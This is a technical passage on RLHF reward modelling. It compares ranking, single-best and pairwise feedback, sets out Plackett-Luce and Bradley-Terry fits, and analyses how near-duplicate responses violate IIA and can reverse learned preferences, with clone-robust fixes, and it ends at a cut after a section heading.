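The InstructGPT team had each rater rank four to nine responses to a prompt, to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over it.

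Repetition was probably the main cause of the overfitting. A response ranked among nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs can use it for eight separate updates. Ouyang and colleagues note that the reward model tended to overfit after one epoch (one pass through the data) anyway.

Their solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a training batch. The loss for a ranking is the average of the ordinary pairwise losses:

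−[2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over all pairs of ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The reward model now scores each response once and uses that score in every pair that contains it. Nine responses need nine passes through the network instead of a separate computation for each of the 36 pairs. The overfitting stopped, and Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy and loss on held-out data, but give no figures.

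Keeping the pairs together reduces the number of separate updates per response, but it doesn't make the pairs independent. Lambert points out that, without dividing by the number of pairs, prompts with more responses would dominate the loss. A ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four. With the division, the two count equally, although the longer ranking contains more information. The Plackett-Luce loss falls between these two weightings because it adds one term per pick, eight for a ranking of nine and three for a ranking of four.

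To test how well the reward models predicted other people's preferences, the team divided its raters into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those in the group left out. Two raters agreed 72.6% of the time. A reward model could exceed that rate because it only has to predict the more common answer. A perfect model could reach anywhere from 73% to 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread across the comparisons.

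### Which splits recover the right rewards

An estimate is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Splitting each ranking into all its pairs gives consistent estimates under Plackett-Luce, even though the pairs depend on one another. The average loss has one term for each pair of responses, and the only data that term uses is how often raters order the pair each way. In the table of six rankings, A beats B in 0.381 + 0.190 + 0.095 of cases, which is 2/3, the Bradley-Terry probability. The other two pairs also match their Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the true rewards minimize every term at once. Dependence between pairs makes the estimates less precise but doesn't change the values they converge to.

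A single-best choice can also be split into pairs. If the rater picks A from A, B and C, then A beats B and A beats C, but the order of B and C remains unknown. If, over many queries, raters pick A 4/7 of the time and B 2/7, the odds of A over B are 2 to 1. These match the odds in a direct comparison of A and B only if independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds.

A third way to split a ranking into pairs is to keep only adjacent responses. This gives the wrong rewards, even though "A beats B" and "B beats C" together imply the whole order. A is directly above B in the rankings A, B, C and C, A, B, which have a combined probability of 0.476. B is directly above A in B, A, C and C, B, A, which have a combined probability of 0.276. The odds that A beats B in these pairs are therefore 1.72 instead of 2.

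| Pair | Odds from all pairs, or from winner against the rest | Odds from adjacent pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1.72 |
| B over C | 2 | 1.84 |
| A over C | 4 | 2.75 |

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the adjacent pairs gives exponentials of about 2.9, 1.8 and 1 instead of 4, 2 and 1. The order is right, but the gaps are too small, and more data would not fix this. The ranking A, B, C is the most common and contributes the most wins for A over C, but using only adjacent pairs discards those wins because B is ranked between A and C.

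Best-worst scaling, which leaves the middle two of four responses unordered, has a milder form of the same problem. For the four explanations of autumn leaves, with exponentials 14, 6, 4 and 1, the true odds of B over C are 1.5, but the odds are 1.58 among the answers that show which of the two ranks higher. A developer can avoid this error by fitting the probability of the answer itself. If the rater picks A as best and D as worst, the probability of that answer is the sum of the probabilities of the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D.

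Splitting rankings into all their pairs has an advantage over using the full Plackett-Luce likelihood when raters don't rank from the top down. For example, a rater might start at the bottom and repeatedly discard the response they judge worst, choosing each remaining response with probability proportional to exp(−r). Every pair still follows the Bradley-Terry proportions, so fitting to all pairs still recovers 4, 2 and 1. The full likelihood makes the extra assumption that raters pick from the top, so on these rankings it converges to about 3.7, 1.8 and 1, which is a small error.

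### What splitting costs

If raters do follow Plackett-Luce, the full likelihood makes better use of each ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses both methods, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, that the features and weights are bounded, and that K stays small. In a language model, the features would be the internal representation just before the final layer. The analysis holds these features fixed, whereas InstructGPT's developers could train the whole network.

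Under these assumptions, both estimates converge to the true weights, and their error shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n for d features and n rankings. For large n, the full-likelihood estimate has the lower variance, as maximum likelihood estimates generally do among estimators of this kind.

Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for limited data seem to favor the split version instead. The upper bound on the error of the full likelihood grows with the square of K, while the bound for the split version doesn't grow with K. They think this difference probably comes from a loose proof, and their simulation supports that view. They drew features and true weights at random in three dimensions, simulated between 10 and 500 rankings of four or nine options, and fitted both models. The full likelihood had the smaller error as the data grew, and its advantage was larger with nine options.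 The simulation generated its rankings from the model that the theorem assumes, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on human rankings.

The saving depends on the rewards, so the theorem gives no single figure for it. The calculation is simple when K responses are equally good and each has its own reward to estimate. A query's worth can then be measured as the number of separate pairwise comparisons, spread evenly over the same responses, that would give equally precise estimates. With the full likelihood, a pick among m responses is worth 2(1 − 1/m) comparisons. A ranking of four responses consists of picks among four, three and two, so it is worth 1.5 + 1.33 + 1 = 3.83 comparisons. If the developer splits the ranking into all its pairs, it is worth 3K(K − 1)/[2(K + 1)] comparisons, which is 3.6 for four responses.

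| Query | Pairs it implies | Worth, full likelihood | Worth, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-best choice of 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ranking of 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Single-best choice of 9 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Ranking of 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

In this case, splitting rankings into pairs wastes about 6% of the rankings with four options and 12% with nine. Counting the six pairs from a ranking of four as six independent comparisons would be a bigger mistake, because they are worth only 3.6. This would make the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.3, or 1.8 for rankings of nine. These figures are only a rough guide to real training, because a neural reward model also learns from similar responses to other prompts.

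Neither method helps with responses that the data barely cover. Zhu and colleagues measure error only in the directions in which the compared responses differ. They construct an example with four possible responses where the one with the highest fitted reward is, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects. They propose scoring each response at the low end of its plausible range, which penalizes rarely seen responses most. They think InstructGPT's penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect.

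### What a longer list adds

An answer can give a developer at most log₂(n) bits of information, where n is the number of possible answers. This limit is 1 bit for a pairwise comparison, 2 bits for a single-best choice among four responses and 4.58 bits for a ranking of four.

An answer carries its maximum number of bits only if every possible answer is equally likely beforehand, and some of the bits it carries are noise. Rankings in the 4, 2, 1 example have an entropy of 2.24 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 for three options. But someone who already knew the three rewards exactly would be just as uncertain about the next ranking, so for them all 2.24 bits are noise.

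Single-best choices look less useful when measured by precision than when measured by bits. A pick among four equally good responses carries twice as many bits as a pairwise comparison but adds only as much precision as 1.5 of them. For m equally good responses the figure is 2(1 − 1/m), so it stays below two however many options are shown. Research on bandit problems, in which an algorithm decides what to show next, supports the same conclusion.

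*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) considers an algorithm that shows k of n options at a time and must find one within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. If raters name only the winner, the algorithm needs on the order of (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) queries, whatever the value of k. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) similarly finds that larger sets don't speed up learning the order of all n options if raters only pick a winner. These results ignore constant factors, so a gain of up to a factor of two is still possible. The battling bandits paper does find an improvement when raters rank the top few options.

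Single-best choices look even worse when reading time is taken into account. Four responses split into two pairwise queries are worth two comparisons, while the same four are worth 1.5 in a single-best choice and 3.8 in a full ranking. If raters spend most of their time reading, it makes little sense to show them four responses and ask only for the best.

People may order the lower places in a ranking less carefully than the top ones, especially in long lists, but the figure for rankings assumes equal care throughout. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small K because people struggle to compare many items, and they cite a recommendation to ask about no more than seven. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses at a time.

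*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) compared rankings with single-best choices in a driving simulator and a moon-landing game, using simulated raters. The researchers ran each condition eight times, with 25 queries per run. They measured how closely the learned weights on features such as speed and distance matched the true weights in direction. Rankings did significantly better than single-best choices with both three and five options. Rankings of three did as well as single-best choices from five, which fits the similar amounts of information the two formats can carry, at most 2.58 and 2.32 bits per answer.

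Palan and colleagues had a practical reason to want more information from each query. In their study with a physical robot, the software needed about 45 seconds to generate a query, and several of the 15 participants complained about the wait. Language model developers have a different problem, because they can easily sample another response but an annotator needs time to read it.

Theorists were slow to show any benefit from longer lists when learning continues while the policy collects new data. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier guarantees for ranking feedback fail to improve as lists get longer, and can even get worse. One example is the bound that grows with the square of K, which quadruples when K goes from two to four.

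Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, report that Lee and colleagues proved that longer rankings reduce the amount of data needed under Plackett-Luce, provided that the algorithm selects informative options. They also report that splitting the rankings into pairs took less computation than fitting Plackett-Luce and could perform better in practice. The better performance is compatible with the large-sample theory, because the loss from splitting is only a few per cent for short lists and other differences between two algorithms can easily outweigh it.

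### Choosing which options to show

A developer learns little from asking someone to compare a good explanation of autumn leaves with an obviously wrong one, because the answer is predictable. Active selection is meant to avoid such queries. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing responses that differ in features that earlier queries have covered poorly. The algorithm in Palan's experiments keeps a range of plausible reward functions and looks for options for which even the least informative answer should rule out a large share of them.

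Choosing queries is harder when there are many options, because a pool of 100 contains about 3.9 million different sets of four. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) choose among such sets using a D-optimal design, which makes the joint confidence region for the unknown parameters of the Plackett-Luce model as small as possible. The Frank-Wolfe method, the standard way to compute such a design, repeatedly finds the set that would add the most information and gives it more weight. Checking every set in every round would take too long, so Thekumparampil and colleagues check a random sample. They tested the method on synthetic and public language datasets. Lee and colleagues list this work among those whose guarantees don't improve with longer lists, so it helps choose sets of a given size but doesn't prove that larger sets are better.

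Developers can also build a ranking out of pairwise queries. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this for robot behaviours, using ordinary comparisons that allow ties. Reusing earlier answers reduces the number of comparisons needed. Once nine responses are in order, a rater can place a tenth with at most four comparisons, starting from the middle of the list, and the result implies an order for all nine new pairs. However, one wrong answer early in the search can rank the new response wrongly against half the list.

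### Rankings from an AI rater

Long lists might work better with AI raters than with people, because AI raters don't tire and can rank several options in one call. Katkuri and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks for a robot arm. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, looked at images from the robot's attempts and ranked three, four or five of them by progress on the task. The researchers trained on these rankings in two ways, using the full Plackett-Luce likelihood and splitting each ranking into all its pairs. They also trained on plain pairwise queries. Each method received four queries per training round, and they repeated every run with five random seeds.

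The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts at the end of training. In the columns for rankings, the full likelihood comes first and the split version second. The last column is for training on the simulator's true reward.

| Task | Rankings of 3 | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 5 | Pairwise queries | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74 / 83 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 89 | 89 | 86 |
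| Close a door | 40 / 44 | 48 / 52 | 54 / 47 | 39 | 100 |
| Press a button | 22 / 36 | 41 / 45 | 26 / 7 | 38 | 88 |

The split version did better in six of the nine matched comparisons. The largest difference favoured the full likelihood, 26% against 7% on the button task (p = 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for multiple tests). Katkuri and colleagues read this result as a sign that the full likelihood can help with longer rankings, but they advise caution because the sample is small. The evidence is weak, since one comparison in nine could easily look this good by chance.

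Splitting a ranking of five loses about 8% of its information, according to the calculation for equally good options. Five runs were too few to detect an effect of that size, since the averages in the table have standard errors of up to 22 percentage points.

It is more surprising that rankings didn't clearly beat pairwise queries, because both formats used the same number of queries and a ranking of five is in theory worth about five comparisons. On the drawer task, feedback may not have been the limiting factor, since even the true reward led to only 86% success. The other two tasks left plenty of room to improve. The researchers drew images at random from all past attempts, so many lists probably contained nearly identical-looking images, which the rater may have ordered more or less arbitrarily.

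Katkuri and colleagues also tried a single ranking of three per round on the drawer task. This took 182 calls to the rater per run, compared with 728 for the pairwise method. Success averaged 49% with the full likelihood and 55% with split pairs, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 85% with the full likelihood and from 0% to 100% with split pairs. In a preliminary test on another task, they replaced Luna with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a smaller open model, and none of the resulting policies succeeded.

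## Why near-duplicate options can reverse the learned preference

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails when a query contains two responses with nearly the same content. A standard reward model can then give its highest score to a response that most raters like less. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the error comes from the statistical model, not chance.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three messages that guess a person's favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. A logit choice model then gives "dog" and "cat" equal rewards, and "feline" gets the same reward because it means the same as "cat". When all three messages appear, the model predicts that people will choose each one a third of the time. But dog lovers would still pick "dog", giving it half the choices,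 and cat lovers would divide between the other two.

Economists call this the red bus/blue bus paradox, which *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) credits to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. In its version, commuters prefer the car to the bus by about 1.6 to 1 because driving is faster. The bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue. A logit model that treats the two colours as separate options now predicts only 0.8 drivers for every bus passenger, even though journey times haven't changed.

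The logit model assumes independent errors, which makes little sense for near-duplicates, because a rater who overestimates "cat" will overestimate "feline" too. In a random utility model, each option's value varies randomly and people pick the option with the highest value. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit is the only such model that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

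### A majority that loses

Xu and colleagues built a deliberately simple model, with two kinds of response and two types of rater, to show how strong this effect can be. Each rater likes all responses of one kind equally and places no value on the other kind, so when a query contains several responses of the preferred kind, the rater picks one at random. They suggest conservative and liberal readers of political commentary as an example.

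Suppose 60% of raters want a plain explanation of the autumn leaves and 40% want a technical one. A query shows two wordings of the plain explanation, A1 and A2, and one technical explanation, B. The 60% split evenly, so A1 and A2 each get 30% of the choices and B gets 40%. Xu and colleagues use the same proportions in their example.

The logit model fits those shares exactly when the exponentials of the three rewards are in the ratio 3:3:4, which makes B's reward higher than A1's by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If the same raters had seen only A1 and B, 60% would have picked A1, and A1's fitted reward would have been higher than B's by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Adding a second plain explanation therefore reverses the learned preference, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

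### When the reversal happens

In practice the starting model usually supplies the options, so the mix of kinds varies from query to query. Write s for the probability that a sampled response is of the kind the majority likes. Xu and colleagues prove that, for queries with three or more options, the trained policy ends up writing only the minority's kind if the majority's share of raters is below

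F(s) = (s − s^K) / (1 − s^K − (1 − s)^K)

The result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that gives all responses of one kind the same score. It also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

The denominator is the chance that a query contains both kinds of response, and F is the average share of the majority's kind in those mixed queries. Raters who clicked at random would therefore pick the majority's kind with frequency F. If real raters pick it less often than F, the best-fitting logit model gives it the lower reward.

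For pairs, F = s(1 − s) / [2s(1 − s)] = 1/2 whatever the value of s, because a mixed pair always contains one response of each kind. For three options, F simplifies to (1 + s)/3. The table gives the majority needed to avoid a reversal.

| Options per query | s = 50% | s = 60% | s = 80% | s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
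| 9 | 50% | 60% | 77% | 84% |

The risk of reversal is greatest when the starting model already writes mostly what the majority of raters prefer. If it writes both kinds of response equally often, any majority is enough for its preference to be learned. If it writes the majority's kind 90% of the time, the majority's votes are split among many similar responses, while raters who want the other kind have only one or two to choose from.

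Xu and colleagues' simulations used a majority of 60% and an s of 80%. Policies trained on enough pairs consistently wrote what the majority wanted, but policies trained on larger sets of options consistently wrote what the minority wanted. With three options, these raters are exactly at the threshold, where unlimited data would give both kinds of response the same reward. With four options, the logit fit favours the minority's kind by about 1.35 to 1.

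In Xu and colleagues' objective, the weight on the reward grows with the size of the dataset, so a gap that small leads to a policy that writes only the kind of response the minority prefers. With a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model, the damage depends on the penalty's strength, β. If the starting model writes plain explanations 80% of the time and the fitted odds are 4 to 3 against them, the trained policy writes them 75% of the time when β = 1 and 18% of the time when β = 0.1.

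### Four fits to the same raters

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could convert each answer into several pairwise comparisons, which might be more robust but might have other flaws. They don't work out what would happen, so the calculations below extend their example to do so for A1, A2 and B. The calculations are based on the assumption that raters order A1 and A2 at random when asked for a full ranking.

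Splitting a single-best choice into "the winner beats each of the others" doesn't prevent the reversal. A1 beats B in the 30% of answers that pick A1, and B beats A1 in the 40% that pick B, so the odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of B. When the options are sampled, this method fails at the same threshold F as the logit fit.

Full rankings contain the missing information. 60% of raters put both plain explanations above B, and the other 40% put both below it. When the developer splits the rankings into all their pairs, A1 and A2 each beat B 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit then gives a gap of ln(3/2) in favour of the plain explanations, the same as if raters had compared A1 with B directly.

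The Plackett-Luce fit to the same rankings also favours the majority, but by too much. Let a be the exponential of the reward of A1 and of A2, and set B's to 1. Each ranking with B last has probability a/(2a + 1) × a/(a + 1), and each ranking with B first has probability 1/(2a + 1) × 1/2. Weighted by how often they occur, the log-likelihood is

1.2 ln a − ln(2a + 1) − 0.6 ln(a + 1) + a constant

At the maximum,

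1.2 = 2a/(2a + 1) + 0.6a/(a + 1)

The solution is a = 2, since 4/5 + 1.2/3 = 1.2, so the fitted gap is ln 2.

| Answers collected | Method | Gap in favour of A1 over B | Implied share preferring A1 to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-best choice | Logit model | −0.29 | 43% |
| Single-best choice | Winner against each of the rest | −0.29 | 43% |
| Full ranking | All pairs, Bradley-Terry | 0.41 | 60% |
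| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce | 0.69 | 67% |

The correct share is 60%. The last two rows would agree if these raters followed the Plackett-Luce model.

Plackett-Luce overshoots because it treats each place in the ranking as an independent choice among the remaining options. A rater who wants a plain explanation picks A1 over B and then, with A1 gone, picks A2 over B. The likelihood counts the second pick as new evidence against B, although it follows from the same preference as the first.

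With enough copies, this error can also reverse a preference. Suppose 40% of raters prefer an option that appears in four near-identical versions, and 60% prefer its single rival. Fitting Plackett-Luce to their full rankings gives each copy a weight of about 1.08 and the rival a weight of 1, so the minority's option ranks slightly higher. With three copies, the majority's option still wins. In these examples, near-duplicates lower an option's fitted reward when raters pick only the best response, but raise it when a developer fits Plackett-Luce to full rankings.

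Some earlier language model projects were more exposed to this problem than others. The InstructGPT team split full rankings into all pairs, which is the only method for longer lists in the table that gives the correct gap. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four responses and fitted the logit model, so near-duplicates could have distorted their rewards. Their summarization policies copied whole sentences from the source, which makes overlapping options likely, but that alone doesn't show that any preference was reversed.

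### One answer against three

Xu and colleagues tested whether the reversal also occurs with a neural reward model and real text. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and reported that other prompts gave similar results. GPT-3.5 usually answered in one short sentence, while GPT-4 added some background about Oppenheimer. They sampled 100 answers from each model for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing.

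The researchers then made two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query in the first set contained one answer from each model, while each query in the second contained one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. GPT-4 also served as the rater. For 70% of the choices, they told it to act as someone who wanted to learn more, and for the other 30%, as someone who wanted a concise answer. The rater picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets.

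The researchers trained a reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, on each set for 150 steps and averaged the results over three runs. They tested it on 1,000 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. After training on pairs, the reward model agreed with the simulated rater about 70% of the time and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. After training on four options, agreement fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

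The two-type model predicts this result. GPT-3.5's answer gets about 30% of the choices, while GPT-4's three answers split the other 70%, or about 23% each. The logit fit should therefore favour GPT-3.5 by 9 to 7. When three of the four options are always the kind the majority prefers, the majority must exceed 75% for the fit to favour that kind, so 70% is too small but 80% would have been enough.

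Xu and colleagues explain the result with an example that contains an arithmetic mistake. They imagine a rater who picks the concise answer with probability 2/5 when there is one concise answer and one informative answer. They state that, under IIA, increasing the number of informative answers from one to three would raise this probability to 2/3. The probability would actually fall to 2/11, because the logit weights are 2 for the concise answer and 3 for each informative one, which gives 2/(2 + 9). A probability of 2/3 is correct for three concise answers and one informative one.

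The corrected figure supports the paper's conclusion, and the mistake doesn't affect the proofs or the experiment. Under the logit model, a concise answer that wins 40% of the choices against one informative answer should win only 18% against three. But a rater who doesn't care which informative answer they get will still pick the concise one 40% of the time. To match that 40%, the fitted model has to give the concise answer twice the weight of each informative one.

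### Two methods that fail on pairs

Two other training methods can fail even when every query is a pair. Inclusive learning, which several of the same researchers proposed earlier, is meant to produce a policy that reflects the variety of people's preferences. Instead of a separate reward model, it uses the policy's log-probability of a response as the reward. If 60% of raters prefer one idea to another, training pushes the policy to make each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second.

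The learned preference can reverse when the two ideas have different numbers of wordings. In Xu and colleagues' simulation, the more popular idea has 10 wordings. If the other idea also has 10, the policy expresses the popular one 60% of the time, as intended. If the other idea has 100, the total weights are 10 × 1.5 = 15 for the popular idea and 100 × 1 = 100 for the other, so the popular idea's share drops to 13%.

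Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) trains the policy to make the chosen response more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin. It also compares the probabilities of individual wordings, so it fails in the same way. Xu and colleagues expect both methods to favour long responses, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express can be worded in far more ways than one that takes ten.

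DPO avoids this problem on pairs because it compares each response's probability with its probability under the starting model. The starting model divides an idea's probability among its wordings. DPO then multiplies each wording's probability by the same factor, so the number of wordings doesn't affect the idea's total probability.

### How alike the options must be

The simulated rater in the Oppenheimer experiment follows Xu and colleagues' theory largely by design, because the researchers told GPT-4 which of two tastes to simulate. The experiment shows that a neural reward model makes the predicted error on such data, but it doesn't show that people choose this way. The three-to-one ratio of answers from the same model is also heavy duplication.

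Language models can break IIA for reasons unrelated to similarity. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put survey questions to language models, gives an example from a question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" as an option, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without that option, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the model had given it almost no probability. GPT-4's steady 70% in the Oppenheimer experiment suggests that this kind of instability wasn't a major factor there.

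Real raters are rarely indifferent between two wordings, so it matters what happens when options are similar but not interchangeable. The nested logit model, which *Nested replicator dynamics* attributes to Ben-Akiva (1973) and McFadden (1978), describes such choices. It places similar options in a group, or nest, and treats the decision as two steps. The rater first chooses a nest and then an option within it. A nest's weight in the first step is

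[sum of exp(r/λ) over its options]^λ

and the rater picks each option in the nest with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary logit model. As λ approaches 0, equally good options in a nest come to count as one.

Suppose the raters in the autumn leaves example follow this model, with A1 and A2 in one nest, and 60% still prefer each of these to B in a direct comparison. The table shows the results a developer would get by fitting an ordinary logit model to the raters' choices of the single best response. The correlation in the table is between the errors a rater makes in perceiving A1 and A2, and it equals 1 − λ².

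| λ | Correlation | B's share of choices | Fitted odds of A1 over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 28% | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 32% | 1.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 36% | 0.89 |
| near 0 | near 1 | 40% | 0.75 |

Any similarity between options shrinks the fitted gap, but the preference reverses only when the correlation is above about 0.83. With three similar options and a 70% majority, as in the Oppenheimer experiment, the correlation would have to be above 0.95. Full reversals therefore probably require near-paraphrases or a close vote, but smaller distortions should be common wherever options overlap and raters pick only the best.

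Such overlap is likely in practice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, which recur with different wording, order or length. People also choose a single best response from such lists outside data labelling. For example, Xu and colleagues mention tools that suggest several replies to a support agent, whose pick then becomes training data.

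### Models that allow for similarity

A developer could fit the nested logit model itself. This would correct the result in the autumn leaves example, because with λ near 0 the fitted gap is ln(3/2) in favour of the plain explanations. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026) describes the model as more flexible than the ordinary logit but with far fewer parameters than a model that gives every pair of options its own correlation.

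Nested logit can be hard to fit. *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models* (2025) explains that finding the rewards is a well-behaved problem if λ is known, but estimating the rewards and λ together can leave the fit stuck in a local optimum. This is the usual objection to nested logit, but it matters less for language models because training a neural reward model already has no guarantee of reaching the global optimum.

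Deciding which options belong in the same nest is harder. A transport planner knows which options are buses, but an RLHF developer has new responses for every prompt and would need an automatic measure of similarity. Estimating λ also requires varied queries. If every query shows A1, A2 and B, shares of 30%, 30% and 40% fit any value of λ. The inferred preference would be for B if λ is 1 and for A1 if λ is near 0.

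*Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) develops an alternative choice model in which a set of equivalent options can act as a single option, a property called contractibility. The paper discusses a thought experiment in which someone offers a guest equal numbers of identical cups of coffee, tea and milk, and the number of cups shouldn't affect the choice of drink. The ordinary logit model meets this requirement, because equal duplication leaves every drink with the same share of the options. It fails only when some options have more duplicates than others. *PCMC-Net* (2019) extends the Markov chain model to options described by features, which a reward model would need in order to handle new text.

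Recent papers on reward models differ on whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* drops IIA by allowing the errors of different options to be correlated. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) keeps IIA in a choice model that also lets the rater reject every response. It treats IIA as a tolerable approximation for its setting, but acknowledges that correlated options would need a richer model.

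The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates before raters see them. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often find and merge exact copies, but that near-duplicates are harder to handle. Any similarity cut-off will miss some and may discard real alternatives. A developer can instead keep both plain explanations and count each as half an option in the logit formula, which gives the correct gap of ln(3/2) when raters are indifferent between the two.

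### Pairs are not immune

In Xu and colleagues' model, near-duplicates don't reverse the preference learned from pairwise comparisons because there are only two kinds of response. Any comparison between the two kinds comes out 60 to 40, however many versions of each there are. Pairwise comparisons lose this protection when there are three kinds of response. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-duplicates can change which response gets the highest reward even when the developer collects only pairwise comparisons and has unlimited data.

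The proof uses three types of rater, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. Each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model. The first type ranks the options X > Y > Z, the second Z > X > Y and the third Y > Z > X. The table shows how often each option wins across the whole population. An option's Borda count is the sum of its win rates, including one half for a comparison with itself.

| Option | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Borda count | Borda count with a copy of Z |
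|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 64% | 45% | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Y | 36% | – | 64% | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Z | 55% | 36% | – | 1.41 | 1.91 |

If the data cover all pairs equally, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by Borda count. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate matches its observed one, apart from a small correction for regularization, and a higher predicted win rate requires a higher reward. X therefore ranks first when there are three options.

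Adding an exact copy of Z doesn't change the result of any existing comparison. But Y usually beats Z and X usually loses to it, so the copy adds mostly wins for Y and mostly losses for X. Y moves into first place, even though 64% of raters still prefer X to Y. Without regularization, X's reward goes from about 0.12 above Y's to 0.10 below it. These gaps are small, but training with a small β would magnify them.

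The majority preferences in this proof form a cycle, since X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, but the reversal can also happen without a cycle. Suppose X beats Y 60% of the time and Z 55% of the time, and Y beats Z 70% of the time. The Borda counts of X and Y are 1.65 and 1.60. Adding a second copy of Z raises them to 2.20 and 2.30, so Y now ranks first even though a majority prefers X to each of the other options.

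An added option can reverse the learned preference even if it isn't a near-duplicate. In simulations, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained policies by RLHF on preferences among two or three options. With two, the policy almost always chose the option that the majority preferred. Adding a third made it switch almost completely to the other original option. The paper proposes instead the maximal lottery, a voting rule that picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option would beat the pick on average in majority votes. In both cases, this rule put nearly all the probability on the majority's choice.

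The dataset's composition therefore matters even if raters never see more than two responses at once. Procaccia and colleagues mention deliberate manipulation as well as accidental repetition. In the example with X, Y and Z, someone who wanted Y to win could add more copies of Z without submitting any false preferences.

### Weighting by uniqueness

Procaccia and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry model and change how much each comparison counts. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses are close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the data. The training loss multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of its two responses.

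They illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a square, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its near-copy share the remaining 0.42. Splitting the weight equally among exact copies leaves every weighted win rate unchanged, so X would stay ahead of Y in the earlier example.

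Procaccia and colleagues prove that their method is robust to approximate clones, meaning that if a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two get nearly the same reward and no other reward changes much. The proof assumes that every rater values similar responses similarly and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair to reveal the true win rates. The ordinary fit is not robust even to exact copies, although merging the copies beforehand would solve that problem.

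They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote descriptions focused on romance, art or food. It then compared pairs of them while playing three types of visitor with the same cyclic preferences as in the proof. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, near-duplicates of the food ones. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

The ordinary fit gave romance the highest average reward in the first dataset and art the highest in the second. With the weighted fit, the average rewards were roughly the same in both. The method worked in this test even though each response had only one comparison, far fewer than the theorem requires.

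The test relies on artificial categories, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary requests to describe Paris might produce more balanced answers. They make no claim about how often near-duplicates distort real preference data. The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity and defines the space of possible responses, though other definitions of that space gave similar results in the Paris test. For data with few comparisons per response, Procaccia and colleagues suggest first clustering similar responses and treating each cluster as one option.

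## What pairwise data cannot reveal when raters disagree

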